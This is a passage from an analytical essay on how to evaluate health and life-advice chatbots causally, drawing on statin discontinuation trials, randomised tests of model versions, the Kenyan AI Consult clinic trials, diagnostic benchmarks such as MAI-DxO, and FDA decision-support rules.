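Suppose version A of a chatbot leads to 10 fewer heart attacks, strokes or deaths than version B among 1,000 people asking about statins. Version B leaves 1,000 people asking about their jobs an average of 0.2 points happier on Levitt's scale. That adds up to 200 points, so version A is better overall only if preventing one heart attack, stroke or death is worth more than 20 points. If twice as many people ask about jobs, the threshold rises to 40 points. Outcome data can't determine how many points preventing one of these events should be worth.

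Evaluators could use a common measure of wellbeing to compare different kinds of outcomes, but somebody has to choose the measure, and the ranking of the two versions may depend on that choice. Weisenthal notes that this difficulty arises even within the statin decision, because patients differ in how much they mind the side effects.

Companies can collect user ratings for every kind of request, so it is tempting to use them in place of health outcomes. Weisenthal distinguishes the "chat problem" of producing the answer a user finds most satisfying from the "treatment problem" of choosing the treatment that leaves the patient best off. A user who wants to hear that a statin is unnecessary may give a high rating to a reply that says so, even if following it later leads to a stroke.

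### Which records would exchangeability describe?

The kidney model by Gutman and colleagues learned from patients who had received one treatment or the other. A chatbot learns mainly by imitating text and then by adjusting to people's preferences between replies. For the statin, Weisenthal suggests that a model trained mostly on online discussions of side effects would tend to emphasise them, and one trained on the preferences of health-conscious users might favour diet and exercise. Neither stage of training compares people who stopped a statin with similar people who continued, so the training data has no treated and untreated groups to which exchangeability could apply.

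The preference data also have a causal problem. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers users whose goals influence both the prompts they write and how they judge the replies. Certain kinds of prompt then rarely occur with certain kinds of judgment, which makes it hard to learn what a different user would have preferred.

However, whether anyone can evaluate a model does not depend on how it learned. An auditor could turn each patient's health record into a written question, submit it to the chatbot, and score the answers by off-policy evaluation as if they came from a treatment recommender. Exchangeability would then be an assumption about those health records. The auditor's questions may also contain facts that real users leave out.

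*Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* (Aponte Ribero, Baretella and colleagues, 2025) shows how demanding the assumption is. The study followed 1,028 hospital patients who were taking statins, and counted some of them more than once as they became eligible again. Patients stopped the drug in 133 of the 2,668 resulting entries. Stopping was associated with a 53% higher rate of cardiovascular events or death (hazard ratio 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.06), even though the investigators used clone-censor-weight to handle immortal time.

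Most of the excess came from deaths unrelated to the heart or blood vessels, with an estimated risk of 20% among people who stopped and 11% among those who continued. Aponte Ribero and colleagues judged such an effect medically implausible and concluded that confounding probably explained the difference. The E-value was about 2, whereas an earlier survey had linked a short perceived life expectancy to 50 times higher odds of a doctor advising a patient to stop.

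Like the emulation, STREAM later found that the combined outcome was more common among people who stopped statins. This doesn't necessarily show that the emulation was right, because the two studies may have reached that result for different reasons. In STREAM, heart attacks and strokes were each more than twice as common among people who stopped, according to Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *What Happened When 1,880 Older Adults Stopped Their Statins* (2026), while the emulation found no clear difference in cardiovascular events. About 73% of the emulation's patients also had cardiovascular disease already, whereas STREAM excluded people with it.

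An auditor would have even less data for the job question. An employment survey might record who resigned and how satisfied they were a year later, but probably not how their manager had treated them or how long their savings would last.

### What can be learned from conversation logs?

Transcripts have one clear advantage over health records because people explain themselves in them. A user may tell an AI advisor why they stopped taking a statin, but that reason was missing for 62% of the patients who stopped in Aponte Ribero's data.

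Suppose a chatbot advises 1,000 people to leave their jobs, and leaving has no effect on whether they are satisfied six months later. Of the 400 who have another offer, 300 leave, and 80% are satisfied whether they leave or stay. Of the 600 without an offer, 100 leave, and 40% are satisfied either way. Overall, 70% of those who followed the advice are satisfied, compared with 47% of those who did not, so the advice seems to have worked well. If everyone had told the chatbot whether they had an offer, analysts could adjust for it and find no effect.

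But people don't mention everything. If only half of those with an offer bring it up, the others look the same as people who have none, and following the advice still appears to raise satisfaction by 16 percentage points after adjustment. An empty box on a hospital form at least shows that an answer is missing, but a conversation has no such marker if the question never came up.

Levitt's results contain a real example of the same error. Across all the decisions, people who had made a change were happier two months later than people who had not, but comparing people who got heads with people who got tails showed almost no effect at that point.

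Exchangeability is easier to defend for the chatbot's replies than for the user's actions. Fresh and Shin doubt that the recorded history of a conversation captures everything that influences both the next message and the outcome, which is a serious worry with a human adviser, who may react to a tone of voice. But a text-based model responds only to its input, and chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the operator has logged the complete input, $H$, including hidden instructions, stored memories and search results, then users' unrecorded traits can affect the next reply only through $H$, so given $H$ the reply is effectively randomised.

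The operator can also find out the probabilities, by running the same version on the same input 100 times and counting how often it suggests stopping the statin. If it does so 20 times, a user who actually received that suggestion counts as 1/0.2 = 5 users. With $p(r \mid h)$ for the probability of a reply of type $r$, the average outcome if everyone received such a reply at that point is

$$E[Y^{r}] = E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{R=r\}\,Y}{p(r \mid H)}\right]$$

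This is an inference from the framework, not a published audit. It doesn't require guessing how the adviser chose, which caused a lot of trouble in the sepsis studies, or finding two users with the same history.

The estimate would still measure only the effect of a reply, not the effect of stopping the statin. Replies that suggest stopping may also be longer or warmer, and the estimate combines the effects of all these differences, a problem that Fresh and Shin call feature bundling. If all 100 repetitions advise the user to see a doctor first, the records contain no other advice to compare it with. This may be common for medical questions, since Anthropic describes Claude as recommending human guidance when the stakes are high. The weights also multiply over several exchanges, as they did for sepsis. The log must keep every reply, because users who dislike an answer can ask for another.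 The formula also requires $Y$, which the operator usually does not have.

### A million kinds of user

To learn from what users do, analysts need to compare people in similar circumstances who made different choices. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the person has diabetes or has had a stroke, define $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ kinds of user. Anthropic's sample contained roughly 38,000 requests for guidance. If all of them had been about statins and each had come from a different kind of user, they would have covered less than 4% of the possible kinds, and no user would have had a match for comparison.

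This calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Real features tend to occur together, only those that influence both the choice and the outcome need adjustment, and a statistical model can pool users who are roughly alike. But pooling works only if the model correctly represents which differences matter, and 20 features is a low number for people describing their lives in their own words. Fresh and Shin note that so many histories are possible that each conversation may be effectively unique. The features that matter also change with the decision. Analysts who had identified the right 20 for decisions about statins would have to start again for decisions about jobs, where kidney function is irrelevant and a pension may be crucial.

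### When everyone gets the same advice

Interference is a minor concern when someone asks about stopping a statin, because that decision has little effect on anyone else's heart. It matters much more when someone asks about quitting a job. Suppose a city has 100 better-paid vacancies in some occupation. If 100 people resign to look for one, all of them may succeed. If 1,000 people resign because a popular chatbot encouraged them to, at least 900 will not get one. An estimate made while few people used the chatbot would not account for this, even if it was correct at the time.

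Interference can also happen through the software. Fresh and Shin require that a system's treatment of one user not depend on its earlier conversations with others, and they warn that updates, memory or shared retrieval can violate this. For example, Anthropic studied how people had pushed back against Claude in past conversations and used the patterns to build training data for the next models, so earlier users affected the advice that users of later versions received.

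### Why a pass does not carry over

The conditions describe a decision and the data about it, so an auditor who concludes that they all hold for the statin request has learned nothing about whether they hold for the job request. For example, the accuracy of the chatbot's answers about cholesterol has no bearing on whether employment records contain the reasons people resign.

A pass on a question about stopping a statin may not even apply to a question about starting one. Aponte Ribero and colleagues caution against comparing the two, partly because past treatment may have lasting effects. The European Society of Cardiology reports that STAREE, a trial of starting a statin at 70 or older, excluded anyone with diabetes or dementia. STREAM, a trial of stopping statins, required at least two chronic conditions, so a person with diabetes could qualify for STREAM but not for STAREE.

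Suppose a chatbot advises on 50 types of decision, each with a 90% chance of meeting the conditions. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 50 meet them is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5%. Independence is only illustrative. The same missing outcomes and unrepresentative users affect many decisions at once, so failures probably occur together, which would make a clean sweep more likely. In the extreme case where all 50 pass or fail together, the probability is 90%. The 90% figure is also invented, and it would vary between decisions. But the expected number of failures is five whether or not the chances are independent, and an auditor who has checked only statins doesn't know where the failures are.

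The same model writes all the replies, which is some reason to generalise from one decision to another. If it reported the evidence accurately on 40 topics, that is a reason to expect accuracy on the next. But this is only evidence of how accurately the model reports studies, and those studies can be confounded.

### Checking the claim instead of the advisor

That accuracy may be enough for some questions. If a chatbot tells the 74-year-old what STREAM found, the random assignment in STREAM supports the claim, and nobody needs to emulate a trial from chat logs. On this view, an auditor should check individual claims rather than evaluate the advisor as a whole. Weisenthal similarly suggests that a chatbot could list a statin's risks and benefits, somebody could verify the list, and the doctor and patient could use it to decide. He maintains that a chatbot repeating a guideline is not itself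 solving the treatment problem, but accepts that it can be useful.

How strongly a trial supports such a claim depends on transportability. STREAM's result applies most directly to people like its participants, and not to a 55-year-old who has already had a heart attack. *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (Lin, 2026) notes that the major trials that established the benefits of statins generally did not enrol people over 75. A chatbot that applied those trials' results to an 80-year-old would be extrapolating, even if it quoted them accurately.

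Accurate claims can also lead users to different decisions, depending on which ones a reply includes. A chatbot could truthfully say that stopping met STREAM's standard for being no worse than continuing, or that more of those who stopped had a heart attack or stroke or died over the full follow-up. It could add that stopping brought no measurable improvement in quality of life. Or it could cite a French trial of 1,160 generally healthier people aged 75 and over. Fitness, Health and Nutrition reports that 7.2% of those who stopped in that trial died within three years, compared with 7.9% of those who continued. An audit therefore has to check what a reply left out as well as whether its claims are accurate.

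This approach is less useful for the job question, because much of a good reply would concern the user's own finances, family and manager. Levitt's experiment supports at least one general claim, that quitting made people happier. But that finding applies to people so undecided that a coin toss swayed them. A chatbot could quote it accurately to someone outside that group, such as a user who first thought of resigning after a bad meeting that morning.

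## What can be tested when a single protocol cannot be written?

The company that runs a chatbot controls what the chatbot writes, so it can randomise the advice even though no single protocol covers every decision the advice might influence.

### Randomising the advice

A provider can randomly assign people to one of two versions of a model, to a cautious or direct style of reply, or to have access to the tool or not. The groups then differ only by chance, so exchangeability holds by design and nobody has to list the confounders. If $Z$ is the assigned version and $Y$ is the outcome, the effect of the advice is $E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]$. If the chatbot has a memory, the provider should randomise people instead of messages, because earlier replies influence later ones.

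The comparison does not show the effect of the act the chatbot recommends. Suppose 30% of the users of version 1 start a blood pressure drug, compared with 20% of the users of version 0, and six months later 44% and 40% have normal blood pressure. Comparing people who started the drug with people who did not would bring the confounding back, because they chose for themselves. Analysts can instead divide one randomised difference by the other:

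$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[A \mid Z=1] - E[A \mid Z=0]} = \frac{0.04}{0.10} = 0.40$$

This division gives the drug's effect among people whom the new version persuaded to take it, an improvement of 40 percentage points. The estimate is correct only if the new version discourages nobody from taking the drug and affects blood pressure only through the drug. But a reply that encourages treatment may also mention salt. If that alone raised the share with normal pressure by 1 point, the drug's effect would be 0.03/0.10, or 30 points, so dividing by 0.10 turns a 1-point error into a 10-point error. Levitt's coin toss was less exposed to this problem because the result came with no explanation that could affect the outcome in other ways.

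Such experiments also need many people. Suppose the drug cuts the five-year risk of a stroke from 5% to 4%. A trial that randomised the drug would need about 6,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If the new version changes one decision in ten, the difference between versions is 0.1 percentage points, and the experiment needs about 740,000 people per group. A popular chatbot has enough users, but its operator rarely knows which of them had strokes.

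### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual sources, such as an internet search. Participants read medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and said what the person should do and which conditions might be responsible. Each group produced 600 answers.

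When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users chose the right course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

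Information was lost both in what users told the models and in what they took from the replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the whole scenario, and users then left many of these suggestions out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

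Simulated patients did not reproduce these failures, though they would be a cheaper way to test a chatbot. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on each scenario did not predict how people did on it.

The experiment meas​ures how using a chatbot affects people's answers about an imagined illness, as judged by doctors, but it does not measure anyone's health. It also required chatbot users to send at least one message per scenario, and the researchers replaced 98 participants after technical failures, so the results describe what happens when the chatbot works and people use it. Current models are much stronger than the 2024 models tested and may ask better questions. Higher medical accuracy alone would not help much, since the older models already scored nearly 95% when tested without users.

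### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Two studies randomised access to an AI assistant for clinicians. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they typed. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and they had to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

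*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported on a rollout to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a separate trial in 16 clinics. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and dying.

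| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Size | 39,579 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Quality of recorded decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) with the tool |
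| Results for patients | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without it; not significant | Treatment failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

(The first study's abstract gives 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.)

In both studies, reviewers judged the quality of decisions from the written record, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. That record is a weak proxy for care here because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and clinicians in the trial could copy its suggestions into their notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be only in the notes.

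Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, with an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio favours the tool. This is probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without it, while another contributed 90 and 585. The researchers randomised 103 clinicians rather than the 9,347 individual patients, so such imbalances could easily arise by chance. Adjusting for clinic was reasonable, but the apparent direction of the effect depends on that adjustment. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to 1 more.

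The comparison group may also have been unusual. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so many of its control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using the tool. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had it, which suggests that they were learning from it. If they retained what they learned, the trial understates the benefit of introducing the tool. If they had come to rely on the tool and performed worse without it than before the rollout, the trial overstates the benefit.

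Neither study shows what would happen if clinicians always followed the advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts from the trial, they followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Use can also change over time, as in *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a four-week emergency department pilot in which clinicians used the assistant less and less.

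Agweyu's team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients. The team also asks which outcome suits a general-purpose tool in primary care, where results for any single disease would not capture its value. One answer is to evaluate one decision at a time instead of looking for a single outcome.

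### Auditing one decision at a time

A slice audit evaluates the advisor on one kind of decision. It works best for frequent, high-stakes decisions that have few options and whose outcomes appear in health records. The auditor writes a protocol for each kind of decision audited, and on all others the advisor gives information but no recommendation. This procedure extends Gutman's framework for treatment recommenders and is not a published standard.

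One decision that could be tested is whether to start a drug for moderately raised blood pressure. The table assumes that an AI assistant advises doctors at clinics with no settled rule for treating these patients. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Component | Protocol | What the logs need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with a systolic pressure of 140 to 159 at two visits, no blood pressure drug in the past year, and no previous heart attack or stroke | Every reading and its time, earlier prescriptions and diagnoses |
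| Treatment strategies | Start one drug within a week, or start none unless the pressure reaches 180. Follow the assistant's choice, or treat as usual if it defers | Drugs prescribed and collected, and reasons for later changes |
| Assignment | The doctor's own choice, assumed to be as good as random among patients with the same recorded features | What the doctor intended before seeing the advice, and why |
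| Start and end of follow-up | From when the assistant has the second reading, for five years | Times of the reading, advice, decision and dispensing; the date anyone leaves the clinic |
| Outcome | Stroke, heart attack or death | Links to hospital and death records |
| Causal contrast | Policy value compared with usual care | The assistant's advice for every eligible patient, whether or not a doctor saw it |
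| Analysis plan | Weighted and doubly robust estimates, planned in advance | The complete input, the model version, and how often repeated runs give each answer |

Penda's system already produced some of these logs by running in "shadow mode" for clinicians without access and recording the signals they would have seen. The records also show two ways a slice audit could go wrong.

The first concerns eligibility. In Agweyu's trial, 23 of 132 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment when clinicians had the tool, compared with 36 of 153 when they did not. The difference was not significant, but even a significant one would have been hard to interpret, because the tool may have influenced who was diagnosed. The two groups of diagnosed patients are therefore not the groups that randomisation created. Defining eligibility by blood pressure readings taken before the tool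 gives any advice avoids this problem.

The second is about timing. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have collected medicines when the advice appeared. An audit that relied on the order of entries in the notes would miss this, so the logs need to record when medicines were dispensed.

About 3% of the trial's patients had a new diagnosis of high blood pressure, and about a fifth of those started treatment. At Penda's rate of over 1,000 visits a day, that might mean 11,000 new diagnoses and 2,300 treated patients a year. That many patients would be useful, but strokes take years to accumulate, and the provider will have replaced the model by then. The auditor could still use the data by running the new model on the stored inputs and estimating its policy value from the same patients' outcomes. The effect of showing doctors the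 old model's advice does not carry over to the new model, since doctors may respond to it differently.

Exchangeability still needs an argument, since a doctor may hold back from treating someone who looks frail or does not want another tablet.

Deferring on questions outside the audited slice is harder for a chatbot than for a purpose-built recommender, because the chatbot first has to recognise which questions fall inside the slice. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions do. If the chatbot correctly accepts 95% of those and wrongly accepts 3% of the rest, it makes 190 recommendations inside the slice and 294 outside it, so about 61% of its recommendations would concern decisions that nobody had audited. An auditor should therefore test how accurately the chatbot identifies questions inside the slice, as well as the advice it gives.

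### Questions that trials have already answered

An auditor without health records can test how the advisor handles conflicting evidence. Observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protects the heart and that digoxin increases deaths, but randomised trials contradicted both findings. The auditor can turn such conflicts into patient cases, without naming the trials, and check whether the advice follows the stronger evidence. The cases should include treatments that work, such as beta-blockers for heart failure, which appeared ineffective in the British records, so that an advisor that expresses doubt about every treatment does not get a perfect score. This test is also an inference from the framework.

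The main weakness of this test is that the model may have memorised the answers. The hormone trial's results have been public since 2002, so they probably appear many times in the internet text used to train a model. A model that repeats them may help a patient, but this does not show that it would detect confounding where no trial exists.

The auditor can reduce this problem by turning off web search and using trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended. For example, the auditor could give a model trained before October 2026 the two observational studies of early vasopressin and ask it to predict the result of VASSPR. Recording predictions before a trial's results come out is even better, as the Swedish team did with its beta-blocker analysis.

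Recent trials are scarce, so the results will be imprecise. On 20 yes-or-no questions, someone guessing has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, but a model with 70% accuracy will get fewer than 15 right more than half the time. The auditor also needs a simple baseline for comparison. If 14 of the 20 trials found no significant difference, a chatbot that always predicts no difference scores 70% without weighing any evidence.

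The auditor also writes clear, complete questions, which many of Bean's participants did not do. A good score therefore shows what the model can do when it has the right information, but doesn't show what its users will get from it.

### Why diagnostic accuracy is different evidence

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, works through a medical case by requesting information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported on the study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October. The system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

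The system is clearly better than individual physicians at this task, but how much better depends on the comparison, as it would in a trial. An earlier version scored up to 85%, which *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described as more than four times the physicians' rate. Physicians in the new study had references and did well enough to reduce the ratio to 2.3.

Each of these cases has one expected diagnosis, so anyone can check an answer against it. A treatment recommendation can't be checked this way, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on the alternative treatment.

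Better diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better decisions. At the scores on complex cases, the system would correctly diagnose 470 more patients per 1,000 than physicians with references would. If the correct diagnosis changed treatment for 200 of those 470, and the new treatment saved one in ten, the system would save 20 lives, but it would save none if the treatments stayed the same. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers judged the recorded diagnoses more appropriate with AI Consult, but treatment failure did not fall significantly.

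Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. As described, the study will test diagnosis on real patients but not the effect on their health. Safety studies can leave the same gap. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) described a study in which supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds. The study had no comparison group, so it could not estimate an effect. It was also too small to rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, a study of 98 would still have about a 5% chance of including none.

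### What regulators ask for

American rules for decision support focus on how a clinician uses the software. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration explained the exemption again in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to summaries by Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), and the CITI Program, exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient data and trusted references, and must support a clinician's decision without driving it. The fourth condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, as Covington words it in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

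None of these conditions requires evidence that following the advice improves outcomes. Independent review works well when a recommendation is based on a trial the clinician can look up. It works less well for one learned from patient records, because explaining the model's reasoning would not reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. Clinicians can also wrongly overrule good advice. In the Kenyan review of red alerts, experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

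The FDA states that its existing device policies still apply to software intended for patients or caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. According to the CITI Program's summary, software intended for these users generally meets that definition. The rules depend on what software is intended for, so they are harder to apply to a chatbot that its developer offers for no particular purpose. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the revised guidance does not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

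The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so Penda could use the tool without first showing the regulator that it helped patients.
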